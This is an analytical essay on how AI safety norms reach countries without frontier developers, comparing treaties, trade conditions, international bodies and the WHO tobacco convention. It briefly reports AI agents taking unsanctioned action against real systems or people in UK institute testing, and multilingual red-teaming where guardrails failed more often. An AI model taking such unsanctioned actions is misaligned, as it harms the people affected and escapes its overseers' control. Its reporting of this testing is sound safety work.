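# How AI safety norms spread to states without frontier AI developers: treaties, trade conditions, international organisations, expert networks and NGOs compared

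## AI safety norms, the channels they travel by, and what states have adopted so far

Companies in the United States and China train the most capable artificial intelligence models, but hospitals, banks and students in other countries use them too, and governments there have to decide which rules should apply. Over the past decade governments, international organisations, companies and campaigners have developed expectations about how to keep AI from doing serious harm, for instance that a developer should test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. Some of these expectations have become law, but many more are in strategies, guidelines and declarations. A country that builds no leading models can adopt them from a treaty, a trading partner, an international organisation, its own scientists or a campaign group. Scholars disagree about which of these routes matters most, and about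 how much of what a country adopts lasts after outside interest fades.

Most political scientists define a norm as a "standard of appropriate behavior" for actors of a given kind. The definition comes from Finnemore and Sikkink's *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, and *Norm Evolution Theory and World Politics* quotes it as one of the most cited in the field. An AI safety norm is a shared expectation about preventing serious harm from AI. It can appear in a statute or in soft law, meaning written rules and recommendations that no court or regulator can enforce directly. Some statutes may not be taken seriously, so counting them is only a limited measure of how far norms have spread.

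### States that build no frontier models

A non-frontier state hosts no developer of the most capable AI models, so it governs systems built elsewhere. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) asked whether any developer headquartered in a country had, by 30 July 2026, trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, the threshold in a Californian law on frontier models. By that test France and Canada are non-frontier states, even though Mistral AI and Cohere train general-purpose models there (models that can do a wide range of tasks and that other firms build products on). Britain also counts as non-frontier, which is more debatable because Google DeepMind works from London under an American parent company.

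The category therefore mixes rich countries with poor ones. Germany, Kenya and Fiji share little else, but each must deal with models from what Schwab and colleagues call "companies it cannot license or tax". The category also does not match the usual division into Global North and Global South, because China has frontier developers and is counted in the South in most statistics, while nearly all Northern countries have none.

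States that build no frontier AI models still have reason to care about safety norms, mostly because developers make the decisive choices and the consequences happen everywhere. Schwab and colleagues give the example of sexual imagery of children. Training data and safety tuning determine whether a model can produce it, and the material can then appear wherever the model is available. Safeguards can also be weaker in some languages than in others. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise in which Singapore had testers attack AI systems in ten Asia-Pacific languages. The guardrails were weaker in the regional languages than in English, and more of the attacks succeeded. A developer that tests mainly in English may not notice this, so a government whose citizens speak Thai or Indonesian has a reason to do its own testing.

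Dependence on foreign AI systems is a second reason. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, argue that countries outside the leading AI economies often have to adopt systems trained on Western data, which work poorly in local conditions. These countries also have the least equipment for checking the systems. Cai and Guan (2026), in *The Differentiated Global South*, report about 260 data centres in Africa and more than 4,400 in the United States. They conclude that taking part in negotiations does little for a state that cannot evaluate a model or regulate the AI it buys.

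For many governments, getting a fair share of AI's benefits (computing power, skills, software in local languages) is more pressing than safety, as Schwab and colleagues concede before setting the point aside. They also report the view of the writer Anton Leicht, who thinks that states without a frontier developer waste their effort when they try to constrain frontier development. He argues that the US government will not accept foreign limits on its companies, and that enforcement against those companies is politically fragile. He thinks these states should concentrate on how their own hospitals, banks and ministries use the models. His objection does not apply to most safety norms, because only some of them are aimed at developers.

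### What a safety norm can ask

The easiest demand for a non-frontier state to meet is to impose duties on whoever deploys or buys an AI system, because its courts can reach those parties. For example, Japan's 2026 guideline on government purchases of generative AI requires suppliers to complete check sheets that include testing. The system must be verified before release and checked again after a major update of the underlying model. The guideline binds only those who want to sell to the government, but that may be enough when the government is a large buyer.

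Under incident reporting, a firm or agency tells an authority when an AI system has caused serious harm. Brazil's National Council of Justice, which administers the country's courts, requires courts to report adverse events involving generative AI within 72 hours. Schwab and colleagues argue that an effective reporting duty needs a recipient, a trigger, a deadline and a consequence for failing to report. If any of these is missing, the duty becomes hard to enforce. A rule to report "promptly", for example, sets no date after which a report is late.

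A state has testing capacity if it can examine models itself or have someone competent do it. The best-known case is the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models that companies choose to submit for dangerous capabilities and for the strength of their safeguards. The institute has no statutory mandate, but in July 2026 it reported nineteen events, across ten test runs, in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people.

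Bans on certain uses are more familiar legally, because criminal law often already prohibits the underlying conduct. In 2024, Australia made it an offence to transmit sexual material of an adult without consent, including material created or altered with technology. Peru's decree of September 2025 prohibits AI systems that influence people's decisions through subliminal or deliberately misleading techniques.

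Conditions on model providers are the most demanding for a non-frontier state, since the provider is abroad. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and then requires the provider to evaluate it, assess the risks and report serious incidents. South Korea's rule sets a threshold ten times higher and covers only models that also meet two other conditions. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would therefore fall under the EU's heaviest duties but outside South Korea's rule. Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria have drafted bills that would impose duties on providers, but none had become law by the end of July 2026.

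### Channels and mechanisms

A channel is the route by which a norm reaches a state, and five channels dominate the debate. A state can join a treaty, such as the Council of Europe's convention on AI. It can face a trade condition, such as the EU AI Act, which makes access to a market depend on meeting that market's rules. An international organisation such as UNESCO can recommend a policy and help officials write it. Expert networks, and exchanges between researchers and officials, can spread beliefs about what is dangerous and what to do about it. Non-governmental organisations can campaign. Treaties and trade conditions work from the top down, through commitments and pressure between governments, while expert networks, exchanges and campaigns work from the bottom up. Recommendations by international organisations fall somewhere between, since governments vote for them and civil servants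 carry them out. Another view is that the route hardly matters, because politics and administrative capacity inside the receiving state decide what happens to a norm after it arrives.

An older body of research on how policies spread helps explain why a government adopts a norm, which the channel alone does not. This research grew out of attempts to explain the liberal reforms of the late twentieth century. Between 1980 and 2000 the share of democracies among the world's countries rose from under 30 percent to almost 60 percent, and privatisation and open capital markets spread over the same years. Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006), in *Introduction*, the opening article of a symposium on those reforms, define policy diffusion as occurring when one government's decisions are "systematically conditioned by prior policy choices made in other countries". They distinguish four mechanisms that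 could produce it.

**Coercion** means that a stronger party changes what a weaker one stands to gain or lose until it adopts the policy. For example, a lender might agree to rescue a government's finances only if the government sells the state airline. Force is the extreme case, but Simmons and colleagues also include manipulating economic incentives and even holding a monopoly on information or expertise, so a state that depends on a single foreign source of technical advice could count as under pressure.

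**Competition** can spread policies without a stronger party imposing them. A country may cut its company tax because its neighbour has done so and factories might move there. *The Global Diffusion of Public Policies* (2011) summarises the theory as countries competing to attract investment and sell exports by lowering the cost of doing business. Competition could weaken or strengthen safety rules. A government may water down its AI bill to please investors, or copy a strict foreign rule so that its software firms can sell abroad.

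The defining feature of **learning**, according to *Diffusion Across International Organizations*, is that decision-makers use experience, their own or someone else's. For example, a health ministry might look at how a neighbour's ban on smoking in restaurants turned out and adopt the parts that worked.

**Emulation** looks the same from outside, but the government adopts a policy without weighing evidence that it works. For example, it publishes a national AI strategy because every country it regards as a peer has one. The strategy's main use is to make the government look modern and responsible. Simmons and colleagues note that sociologists have described nations as copying their successful peers almost as a ritual.

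The alternative to all four explanations is that each government decides on its own. Simmons and colleagues treat this as the null hypothesis, which a study of diffusion must reject first, and they warn that common shocks can easily be mistaken for diffusion. If transport costs fall everywhere at once, many countries will open their markets at the same time without having paid any attention to one another. Generative AI is a clear example of a common shock. It reached nearly every country within months, so a burst of AI policies from 2023 onwards is very weak evidence of influence.

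Even where influence is plausible, it is hard to tell what kind it was. *The International Diffusion of Competition Laws* reports that the number of countries with laws against cartels and monopolies grew from around twenty in 1980 to over a hundred in 2006. The same growth could have come from lenders insisting on such laws, governments wanting to reassure investors, officials studying the American and European experience, or a competition authority becoming something a modern state has.

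Channels and mechanisms therefore do not match one to one. A trade condition works by coercion if the larger market imposes it, and by competition if exporters ask their own government for it. A treaty might involve any of the four mechanisms. The mechanism matters because it probably affects how long a rule lasts. A rule that a government adopted under pressure should weaken when the pressure ends, while a rule that officials adopted because they were convinced should outlast the people who convinced them. Emulation should produce impressive documents with little implementation, which researchers call decoupling. These are only expectations, and there is at least one good reason to doubt the first. Simmons and colleagues cite the political scientist Vreeland, who argued in 2003 that governments often accept loans from the International Monetary Fund because they want an outsider to impose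 the conditions. A minister who wanted the reform all along may keep it after the lender has gone.

### From a text to a lasting institution

A stricter test of whether a norm has spread than adoption alone involves four steps, and a norm can stall at any of them. Studies of AI policy often treat adoption as the final step.

1. **Text adopted.** The government has formally approved a law, decree, strategy or guideline. Drafts do not count.
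2. **Body created.** Some office, new or old, has responsibility for the rule, with staff, a budget and legal powers.
3. **Powers used.** That office has inspected, refused, ordered or fined somebody.
4. **Survival of a shock.** The rule still operates after its political sponsor has lost office, the grant has run out or the foreign pressure has stopped.

Durable institutional change requires all four steps, and each needs different evidence. Legal databases show the text, budgets and staff lists show whether a working office exists, and case files show whether it uses its powers. Survival can only be judged over time, and most AI rules are too young to have faced a real test. This is the main reason to look at older fields such as human rights, tobacco control and data protection, where rules have been in place for decades.

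Some AI rules have met setbacks before being adopted. South Africa withdrew its draft national AI policy in April 2026. In Chile, a comprehensive AI bill has been before the legislature since 2024. Two Chilean experts told Schwab and colleagues that they did not expect it to go further in its present form, partly because the administration that took office in March 2026 had not supported it.

Countries that join a treaty or accept foreign advice often already intended to do what the treaty required or the adviser recommended. Crediting the channel with the result ignores this selection effect. The problem affects every channel, and comparing members with non-members does not remove it.

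### Responsible AI policy in 135 countries

Adams and colleagues at the Global Center on AI Governance in South Africa have produced the broadest survey of what states have adopted. Local researchers in 135 countries collected laws, strategies, guidelines and evidence of government activity covering November 2023 to September 2025, and reviewers checked the material. The collection contains 376 government frameworks. For each of seventeen policy areas, including safety and security, gender equality, AI literacy and public procurement, researchers recorded whether a country had a framework covering the area, whether the framework was binding and whether the government had taken any action.

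Adams and colleagues found some form of commitment in 128 of the 135 governments they studied, though the kind of commitment differs between governments.

| | Global South | Global North |
|---|---|---|
| Policy areas covered per country, first edition to second | 2.5 to 4.7 | 8.2 to 11.1 |
| Share of covered areas where the framework is non-binding | 78% | 42% |
| Areas that gained an enforceable rule between editions | 9 | 67 |
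| Share of covered areas with evidence of implementation | 45% | 66% |
| Average overall score out of 100 | 27 | 55 |

As Adams and colleagues stress, coverage grew by 83 percent in the South, against 35 percent in the North. But the average Northern country added nearly three areas and the average Southern country about two, so the gap between them widened from 5.7 areas to 6.4. If 78 percent of Southern coverage is non-binding, the typical Southern country has binding rules in roughly one of the seventeen areas.

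Of the 76 gains in enforceable rules worldwide, 67 went to the North, but 51 of these came from EU regulations, chiefly the AI Act, which Adams and colleagues counted separately for each of the 21 member states in their sample. This method fairly describes the protection that people in those countries have, but it is misleading as evidence of how norms spread, because one legislature in Brussels made the decision for every member state. Without the EU gains, the North has 16 and the South nine. That gap is much smaller, though still lopsided given how many more countries the South contains. Peru, Ethiopia and Kyrgyzstan are among the Southern countries with binding texts. Ethiopia's is a 2024 data protection law that gives people the right to contest decisions made by a machine alone, and Kyrgyzstan's is a general digital code from 2025.

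Adams and colleagues record an implementation gap only where they found a framework but no related government action, so a single workshop can be enough to count as implementation. Training courses and workshops were the most common action, found in 70 countries. Only 28 countries had an independent oversight body, 23 had standards or certification schemes, and 22 had systems for monitoring and evaluation. On the four-step test, the 45 percent figure for the South is therefore far too generous as a measure of working institutions. The number of oversight bodies is a closer measure, but it includes every body that exists, whether or not it is used.

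The Index covers responsible AI broadly, including language diversity, workers' rights and environmental impact, which are worthwhile but mostly not closely related to preventing serious harm. Literacy and reskilling programmes can raise a country's coverage without affecting any dangerous system. The indicator closest to an AI safety norm is the one on safety and security, where about thirty countries gained a framework they had previously lacked. Ten of these are in Europe, and nine of those gained theirs through the EU AI Act. The other twenty are in Asia and Oceania, South and Central America, Africa and the Middle East, and they are the more useful cases for studying how norms spread.

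Governments can also act against the texts they adopt. Adams and colleagues found credible evidence in 35 countries that the government had deployed AI of a kind they class as an unacceptable risk, and more than half of these cases involved mass biometric surveillance. They lower a country's score for this by at most a tenth, and acknowledge that a state engaged in serious violations can still score relatively well.

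### Rules for general-purpose models in twenty jurisdictions

Schwab and colleagues studied a narrower question in more detail. They searched the primary legal texts of nineteen non-frontier countries and territories, plus the European Union, for rules aimed at general-purpose AI. They looked for rules on assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting uses or capabilities (and detecting breaches), and reporting serious incidents. They counted a text only if it defined general-purpose AI or a recognised type of it, such as generative AI, or addressed dangers specific to it. When a completed search found no such rules, they recorded that as a finding, which few surveys of AI law do. An outside expert checked the results for each jurisdiction.

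The search produced 101 instruments containing 382 provisions. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of the four areas, so the subject matter has clearly spread. Legal force has not spread with it, since only 85 provisions (22 percent) are in binding law, and the EU and Brazil account for 44 of these. Ten jurisdictions, including Japan, Israel and Switzerland, have no binding provision of their own in national law.

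The pattern is starkest in evaluation. Schwab and colleagues found 136 provisions on testing and verifying AI, of which six are binding. In most of the 136, whoever built or uses the system also tests it. They state in their summary that no jurisdiction outside the EU places a binding evaluation duty on model developers, but their detailed findings list Article 30 of South Korea's framework act as a second binding provision that reaches the entity that built the model. The accurate reading is probably that the EU has such a duty, South Korea may have one, and no other jurisdiction in the sample does.

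Ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no duty of their own to report serious AI incidents, and only three provisions in the whole collection name both a deadline and a penalty. Prohibitions are more common. Of the 127 in the collection, 90 target uses of a system and only 24 target its capabilities. An authority can test for a forbidden capability before release, but it usually learns of a forbidden use after someone has been harmed.

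About four in five of the 144 public bodies named in the texts existed before they received any AI task. Thirty-one were created specifically for AI, and four of those have enforcement powers: the EU's AI Office, two bodies in the United Arab Emirates, and a Kenyan commissioner's office that so far exists only in a bill. Eleven jurisdictions have set up a safety institute or something similar, but outside the EU none of these can make a developer change anything because of a test result. States have been quicker to build laboratories than to give them authority. That may be a sensible order, since a regulator who cannot test a model has little to enforce. However, a laboratory without authority is also easy to close.

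Schwab and colleagues acknowledge that their mapping records only text, and their interviews show that text can mislead. Japan has no binding law on general-purpose AI, yet a Japanese expert told them that firms understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". In the Emirates, a guidance note from the central bank is formally soft law, but a bank that ignores it risks its licence. In both cases practice is stricter than the text, whereas the usual worry about decoupling is that practice falls short of it. The mapping also records the powers a body has on paper but does not cover its staff or budget, and it leaves out defence and national security. It includes twenty jurisdictions, which the researchers chose for variety and for the languages they could read, and Bolivia and Laos are not among them. Across Africa, Okolo and Raji count about thirteen countries with an AI strategy or draft policy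 as of July 2025, all of them soft law. The African Union's continental strategy does not bind its members either.

The two datasets give different pictures of Peru. In the Index, Peru has the widest binding coverage of any Southern state, with thirteen policy areas under a single decree. The mapping lists one Peruvian criminal statute and nothing on risk assessment, evaluation or reporting. Both are accurate, because Peru regulates the use of AI in schools, workplaces and public services but places no specific requirements on the companies behind general-purpose models.

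### Tracing an adoption to a channel

Both datasets record that a text exists, when it appeared and how strong it is, but not why a government adopted it. Research into the causes of adoption needs this information, but it also needs other evidence.

The measures themselves also call for caution, because both draw partly on the channels under study. Adams and colleagues took some of their indicators from UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI. A country that writes its strategy with UNESCO's help will tend to cover the areas that the Index measures, so a high score is poor evidence that UNESCO's advice made the country safer. Schwab and colleagues based their framework partly on the EU AI Act, the work of the OECD (a group of mostly rich economies) and the G7's code for advanced AI, and they warn that this partly explains the EU's good results.

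Similar wording does not show which channel a norm travelled by either. One of the Chilean experts described the government's revised bill as closely modelled on the EU AI Act. That could result from coercion by a large market, competition among exporters, learning from the first mover, or a drafter short of time using a good template. The African Union's strategy shares some of the AI Act's language, as Okolo and Raji note, but sorts risks quite differently, with categories for environmental harm and threats to African values that the EU's tiers lack. This suggests that someone involved in drafting it had read the European text and disagreed with parts of it.

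Showing that a channel led a state to adopt a norm requires knowing the order of events (who adopted what, and when the treaty, loan or visiting delegation arrived), what the drafts said and who wrote them, and how the state compares with similar states that the channel did not reach. Few such studies exist for AI, but there are many on how treaties, trade rules, international organisations, expert networks and campaigns spread norms in older fields.

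## The view that binding treaties spread norms

Most AI rules in states without frontier developers are soft law, and a new government can ignore a strategy or guideline without repealing anything. Advocates of binding treaties think ratification makes a norm harder to drop. In most countries the legislature must approve a treaty first, so a majority of politicians publicly votes for it. The state then owes the duty to other states, and in many legal systems its own citizens can go to court over it. Ratification can also have effects that the government did not intend. Augusto Pinochet's government in Chile ratified the UN Convention against Torture, and other countries later used the convention in legal proceedings against him.

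The Pinochet example comes from the political scientist Beth Simmons, lead author of the article that set out the four mechanisms of diffusion. In *Mobilizing for Human Rights*, Simmons (2009) makes the fullest argument that binding treaties spread norms, focusing on treaties that outsiders hardly ever enforce.

### How ratification could change a country's politics

Simmons concedes much of what sceptics say about human rights treaties. A trade agreement more or less enforces itself, because if Canada shuts out American goods, the United States can shut out Canadian ones. Human rights treaties lack this kind of enforcement, since no state responds to torture abroad by torturing people at home. Governments also dislike punishing allies and trading partners, and breaking a human rights treaty gives other states little reason to think a government will break an arms control treaty too. Any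 effect therefore has to come from inside the ratifying country, and Simmons describes three ways this could happen.

Ratification can change the legislative agenda. A government that mildly favours abolishing the death penalty may never push for it, but once a treaty on the subject is open for ratification, doing nothing starts to look like opposition. The treaty also gives legislators one text to vote on, where rival bills might have split the majority for reform. Simmons expects this to matter most where presidents have little control over what the legislature debates, because negotiating treaties is one of their few ways to put a question before it. The agenda effect is limited to countries whose leaders already lean towards the norm, but it partly answers the concern about selection, because a willing government may act years earlier than it would have without the treaty.

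Ratification can also give litigants a legal basis for their claims. In some countries a ratified treaty is directly part of national law, and the Dutch constitution voids statutes that conflict with one. Elsewhere, often in countries with a British legal tradition, parliament must first pass a law to implement the treaty. Israel's Supreme Court ruled that certain interrogation methods broke the country's duties under the torture convention. Parliament could still have permitted the methods, but only by legislating for them openly. Litigation needs independent judges and people who know their rights. The political scientist Gerald Rosenberg has argued that even in the United States, court victories added little to what the civil rights movement was already achieving. Simmons replies that a lawsuit can publicise a cause and bring in supporters, sometimes even when the plaintiffs lose.

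A treaty gives activists a claim they can make in public. Simmons argues that people organise when they badly want a right they lack and think they have a chance of getting it. A treaty can make them want the right more by presenting something they had put up with as a violation. It can also make success seem more likely by committing the government in advance and attracting lawyers, opposition parties and businesses that need good foreign relations. After India ratified the UN convention on women's rights in 1993, its National Commission for Women used the ratification to press the government for specific programmes.

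Simmons expected uneven results because two quantities multiply: the unmet demand for rights and the chance of success. To illustrate with invented numbers on a scale from 0 to 1, a settled democracy might have a demand of 0.1 and a chance of 0.8, which gives 0.08. A stable dictatorship might have 0.9 and 0.05, which gives 0.045, and a country in transition might have 0.6 and 0.4, which gives 0.24. Consistent with this pattern, she found that rights improved on average after ratification, and improved most in the large and varied group of countries that are neither stable autocracies nor stable democracies.

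Simmons tested this view with measures such as fair trials, torture, girls' schooling and child labour, and with case studies of Chile, Israel, Japan and Colombia. Earlier statistical work had found no improvement after ratification, and Simmons (2012), in *Reflections on Mobilizing for Human Rights*, grants that no single indicator or story is conclusive, though she calls the evidence as a whole "pretty compelling". She also reports a survey experiment that asked opinion leaders in the United States and Colombia whether the government should limit psychological abuse of detainees even at some cost to intelligence gathering. A random half also read that the torture convention, which their country had ratified, outlaws such abuse. Simmons concludes that people who know of a treaty commitment hold their government to it. Random assignment makes the design a good one, but the experiment measured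 survey answers rather than actions such as suing a ministry.

All three routes need somebody inside the country who wants the treaty kept. Someone wrongly refused a benefit by an algorithm has a clear reason to want this. It is much less clear who would go to court over a foreign company's poor testing of its model for dangerous capabilities, since nobody has been harmed yet. For norms of that kind, a treaty on a dangerous product is probably a closer comparison than one on torture.

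### How the tobacco treaty works

Governments adopted the World Health Organization's Framework Convention on Tobacco Control in 2003, and it entered into force in 2005. By July 2020 it had 181 parties. A framework convention sets general duties and leaves most of the detail for later, but this one included some numbers from the start. Health warnings must cover at least 30 percent of the main faces of a cigarette pack and should cover half, and a party has three years to comply. The warnings may include pictures. Parties must protect people from smoke in indoor workplaces, public transport and indoor public places. On tax, the treaty calls only for policies that contribute to reducing consumption and sets no rate.

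Puska and Daube (2018), in *Impact assessment of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control*, describe the institutions that sustain the treaty. A conference of the parties meets every two years, and a secretariat in Geneva supports countries and collects their progress reports. The conference has added guidelines on individual articles, including those on warning labels in 2008 and on tax in 2014, eleven years after the treaty was adopted. The guidelines are not binding by themselves, but governments and judges use them. In Sri Lanka, people involved in tobacco policy said the guidelines' statement that no level of exposure to smoke is safe helped defeat the industry's challenge to a smoking ban.

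Article 5.3, the treaty's most unusual provision, obliges parties to protect their tobacco policies from the commercial interests of the tobacco industry. Kenya wrote nearly all the measures in the accompanying guidelines into its 2014 regulations. Brazil, Turkey, Britain and several others adopted only internal rules for officials who deal with tobacco companies.

### Which tobacco laws followed ratification

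Hiilamo and Glantz (2021), in *Global Implementation of Tobacco Demand Reduction Measures*, compared the laws of 193 countries before the treaty and in 2018 or 2019. For smoking bans, warnings and advertising, they took the baseline from tobacco companies' own country-by-country records of the rules they faced in 1997. They tested whether countries that had ratified earlier were more likely to have each measure, controlling for the country's existing measures, income and state fragility.

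| Measure | Countries with it in 1997–99 | Countries with it in 2018–19 | Change in odds per year since ratification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large picture warnings on packs | 0% | 58% | +17% |
| Smoking ban in indoor offices | 7% | 45% | +13% |
| Smoking ban in pubs | 0% | 40% | +13% |
| Ban on tobacco sponsorship | 11% | 30% | +10% (uncertain) |
| Ban on advertising where tobacco is sold | 12% | 51% | +8% (uncertain) |
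| Tax of at least 75% of the price (102 countries) | 13% | 20% | −11% (uncertain) |

An extra 13 percent a year multiplies the odds by about 3.4 over ten years, which would raise a country's chance of banning smoking in pubs from one in four to slightly better than even. The before-and-after figures alone are weak evidence, because knowledge of the harm from smoking was spreading everywhere. The comparison by year of ratification is better evidence, but governments that ratified early were probably keener on tobacco control to begin with, and neither income nor state fragility measures keenness. The study covers only laws, and Hiilamo and Glantz had no data on enforcement. Researchers disagree about how far the treaty reduced smoking.

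Tax is an important exception, because raising tobacco tax is among the most effective ways to cut smoking. Hiilamo and Glantz suggest that governments neglected the loosely worded tax duty and worked on the clearer ones. They add that finance ministries, which set taxes, often have closer contacts with the industry than health ministries do. The vagueness explanation fits most of the results, but picture warnings are harder to explain this way, because they spread faster than anything else in the table even though the treaty made them optional. A clear recommendation may be enough when a health ministry can act on it alone.

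The treaty's own 2018 progress report counted 64 percent of parties as implementing the tax article, while the World Health Organization's separately checked data show that a fifth of countries tax at the recommended level. The two figures measure different things, but Hiilamo and Glantz think the first is inflated, partly because it relies on what governments choose to submit.

The treaty's conference also commissioned an independent expert group, which visited twelve countries in 2015 and 2016 and interviewed 350 people. According to *Impact of the WHO FCTC on tobacco control* (Craig, Fong and colleagues, 2019), the interviewers asked whether the government would have taken the same measure as quickly and in as strong a form without the treaty. In Kenya, Bangladesh, Sri Lanka, Iran and Madagascar, interviewees said there had been no national tobacco law before ratification, mainly because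 of industry pressure. Iran had tried and failed three times to pass one before it ratified the treaty in 2005, and it passed a law in 2006.

Several of the accounts match the routes Simmons describes. In Pakistan, interviewees said the treaty had moved tobacco to the top of the health agenda. Courts in Sri Lanka, Kenya and Britain cited it when they upheld warnings, regulations and plain packaging, respectively, against industry lawsuits, and so did the arbitrators who ruled for Uruguay. Kenya's 2010 constitution makes ratified treaties part of national law, which gave its tobacco regulations a stronger legal basis, but litigation still delayed them until 2017.

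These interviews deserve somewhat less weight because the countries had volunteered, all had some tobacco policy to show, and 217 of the 350 interviewees represented governments. Puska and Daube admit that causation is hard to prove and that much progress would have come without the treaty. Still, two details are hard to explain without the treaty. Iran's law passed on the fourth attempt, straight after ratification. British health officials found it much easier to win support across parties for measures on tobacco than on alcohol, which has no treaty, because they could present the tobacco measures as part of a global commitment. The British comparison is useful because the country and civil service are the same and the products are reasonably similar.

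### What the AI convention requires

In September 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature. The treaty (Council of Europe, 2024) obliges each party to ensure that the use of AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Parties must take measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce risks, and these must require testing before first use and after significant changes, but only "where appropriate". People whom an AI system significantly affects must be able to complain to an authority and to get enough information to contest a decision. Each party must consider whether it needs to ban certain uses, and may conclude that it does not.

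The convention sets stricter requirements for institutions. Each party needs at least one independent oversight body with the powers, expertise and resources to do its job, which covers much of what a durable institution needs. Each party must report within two years of joining and periodically after that. A conference of the parties can interpret the convention or propose additions. The convention contains no computing threshold, no deadline for reporting an accident and no list of prohibited uses, so governments could comply in very different ways.

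States have even more latitude over private companies. The duties apply in full to public authorities and to firms acting for them. For other private firms, a state must "address risks and impacts", either by applying the convention's principles or by taking "other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies. Norway has chosen to apply the principles, while Ukraine has chosen other measures without specifying them. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed the published drafts and found that negotiators lowered the level of protection during the talks, partly by deciding to regulate private firms only indirectly. States settled the contentious points in confidential sessions, so the drafts do not show who asked for which changes.

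The convention does not cover national defence, nor does it cover research on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with people's rights. Parties also need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (Opinio Juris, 2024) calls this a "blanket exemption" and notes that it covers security work by any type of organisation. "Blanket" is slightly too strong, since the convention still expects such activities to respect international human rights law. But the exemption removes the convention's own remedies where citizens may need them. Mass biometric surveillance was the most common unacceptable use that Adams and colleagues found, and a government can easily describe it as a security matter.

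### Who has signed

The convention had 21 signatories by 23 October 2026, according to the record in the Dutch Treaty Database, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. Ten signed on the opening day, and the most recent, Albania, signed in June 2026. Only the European Union has ratified it, on 15 May 2026. The convention enters into force three months or slightly more after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members, according to the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member, so at least three of the remaining four ratifications must come from members. The convention was therefore not in force at the time of the record, more than two years after it opened for signature. The tobacco treaty took about as long to go from adoption to entry into force.

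Twenty of the signatories are states, and all but the United States are non-frontier states if Britain is counted as one. Seven of these nineteen were candidates for EU membership when they signed: Albania, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia and Ukraine. Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway already belong to the EU's single market and adopt many of its rules. Of the nineteen, only Canada, Israel, Japan and Uruguay lie outside Europe, and all four are high-income countries. No state in Africa, South Asia or Southeast Asia has signed.

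Simmons's theory makes the EU candidates a promising group, because most are young or unsettled democracies, where she found the largest effects. But the convention's influence would be especially hard to prove there, because candidates must adopt EU law, including the AI Act, before they can join. An Albanian AI statute, for example, would be poor evidence that the convention had any influence. The EU's own ratification also adds little evidence, because the EU declared that it would apply the convention to private companies through the AI Act, which it had already passed. Uruguay would be the most informative case, since it faces no comparable pressure to adopt European rules, but it has not ratified the convention.

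### How far the tobacco comparison holds

When negotiations on the tobacco treaty began, governments already had decades of evidence that smoking kills and a fairly settled list of remedies. A World Health Organization committee had drawn up a blueprint in 1979. Statisticians could also measure results by counting smokers and cigarettes sold.

Many national texts on AI include testing before release, incident reporting and human oversight, so there is a rough list of measures. But there is no agreement on what a good test consists of or which result should stop a release, whereas an inspector can tell within a minute whether a pub is smoke-free. The worst harms that AI safety norms aim to prevent are rare or have not happened, so their absence shows little about whether a rule works. Even ordinary accidents often go uncounted, since many governments don't require anyone to report them. Narrower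 subjects such as sexual imagery of children are closer to the tobacco model, because the police can count cases and the goal is widely shared.

The two treaties also treat industry differently. Company representatives took part in the AI negotiations as observers, and in October 2026 the Council of Europe signed a cooperation agreement with Microsoft to promote human rights in the age of AI (Council of Europe, 2026). The tobacco treaty's secretariat would be very unlikely to sign a comparable agreement with a cigarette maker. AI companies make useful products, and governments need their help to examine models, so copying the tobacco treaty's rule against industry interference, Article 5.3, in full would make little sense. But the expert group on tobacco found that industry interference was the greatest obstacle to the treaty, and the AI convention has no rule against interference by AI companies.

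Defenders of starting with a framework can answer some of these objections. Stoyanova lists the reasons the Council of Europe's preparatory committee gave for this approach in 2020: detailed duties would be premature, states would accept general ones more readily, and rigid rules might obstruct innovation. She argues that abstract duties are not necessarily weak. The European Court of Human Rights regularly consults other Council of Europe treaties when it interprets its own, so the convention's principles could shape its judgments. The tobacco treaty partly supports this approach, because its guidelines came years after the text and judges relied on them. The AI convention's preamble likewise foresees further instruments on specific issues.

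The argument that detailed rules were premature is convincing for frontier models, because any test written into a treaty in 2024 would already be out of date. The claim that general duties attract states has less support so far, with one ratification in two years. Adding the detail later is also difficult in practice, because the conference that would do it cannot formally meet until the convention is in force. If four more states had ratified in December 2026, at least three of them members of the Council of Europe, the convention would have entered into force on 1 April 2027, and the first national reports would have been due by April 2029.

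## The view that market access and trade conditions spread norms

Only the European Union has ratified the AI convention, but EU law already affects companies in countries that have not signed it. A firm in Seoul or São Paulo that wants European customers has to follow European rules, and may then find it simpler to follow them everywhere. Because this requires no negotiation between governments or vote in a foreign parliament, some scholars think market access spreads norms better than treaties do. Governments can also use access to their markets deliberately, by writing conditions into trade agreements. Some conditions that the United States has negotiated since 2025 could instead discourage AI rules.

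### Bradford's Brussels effect

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels Effect" for the EU's ability to set standards abroad unilaterally. In *The Brussels Effect*, Bradford (2012) argued that the EU was the only jurisdiction able to do this across many areas of law, from antitrust and privacy to health and the environment, and that other states could do little to stop it.

The Brussels effect takes two forms. In the de facto form, firms apply EU rules to customers elsewhere although no local law requires it, and in the de jure form, governments pass laws resembling the EU's. Only the de jure form can give a country an institution of its own. Either form can occur without the other. People in a country with no privacy law may still get European privacy settings from an American software company, and a ministry may copy an EU law even though hardly any local firm sells to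 Europe.

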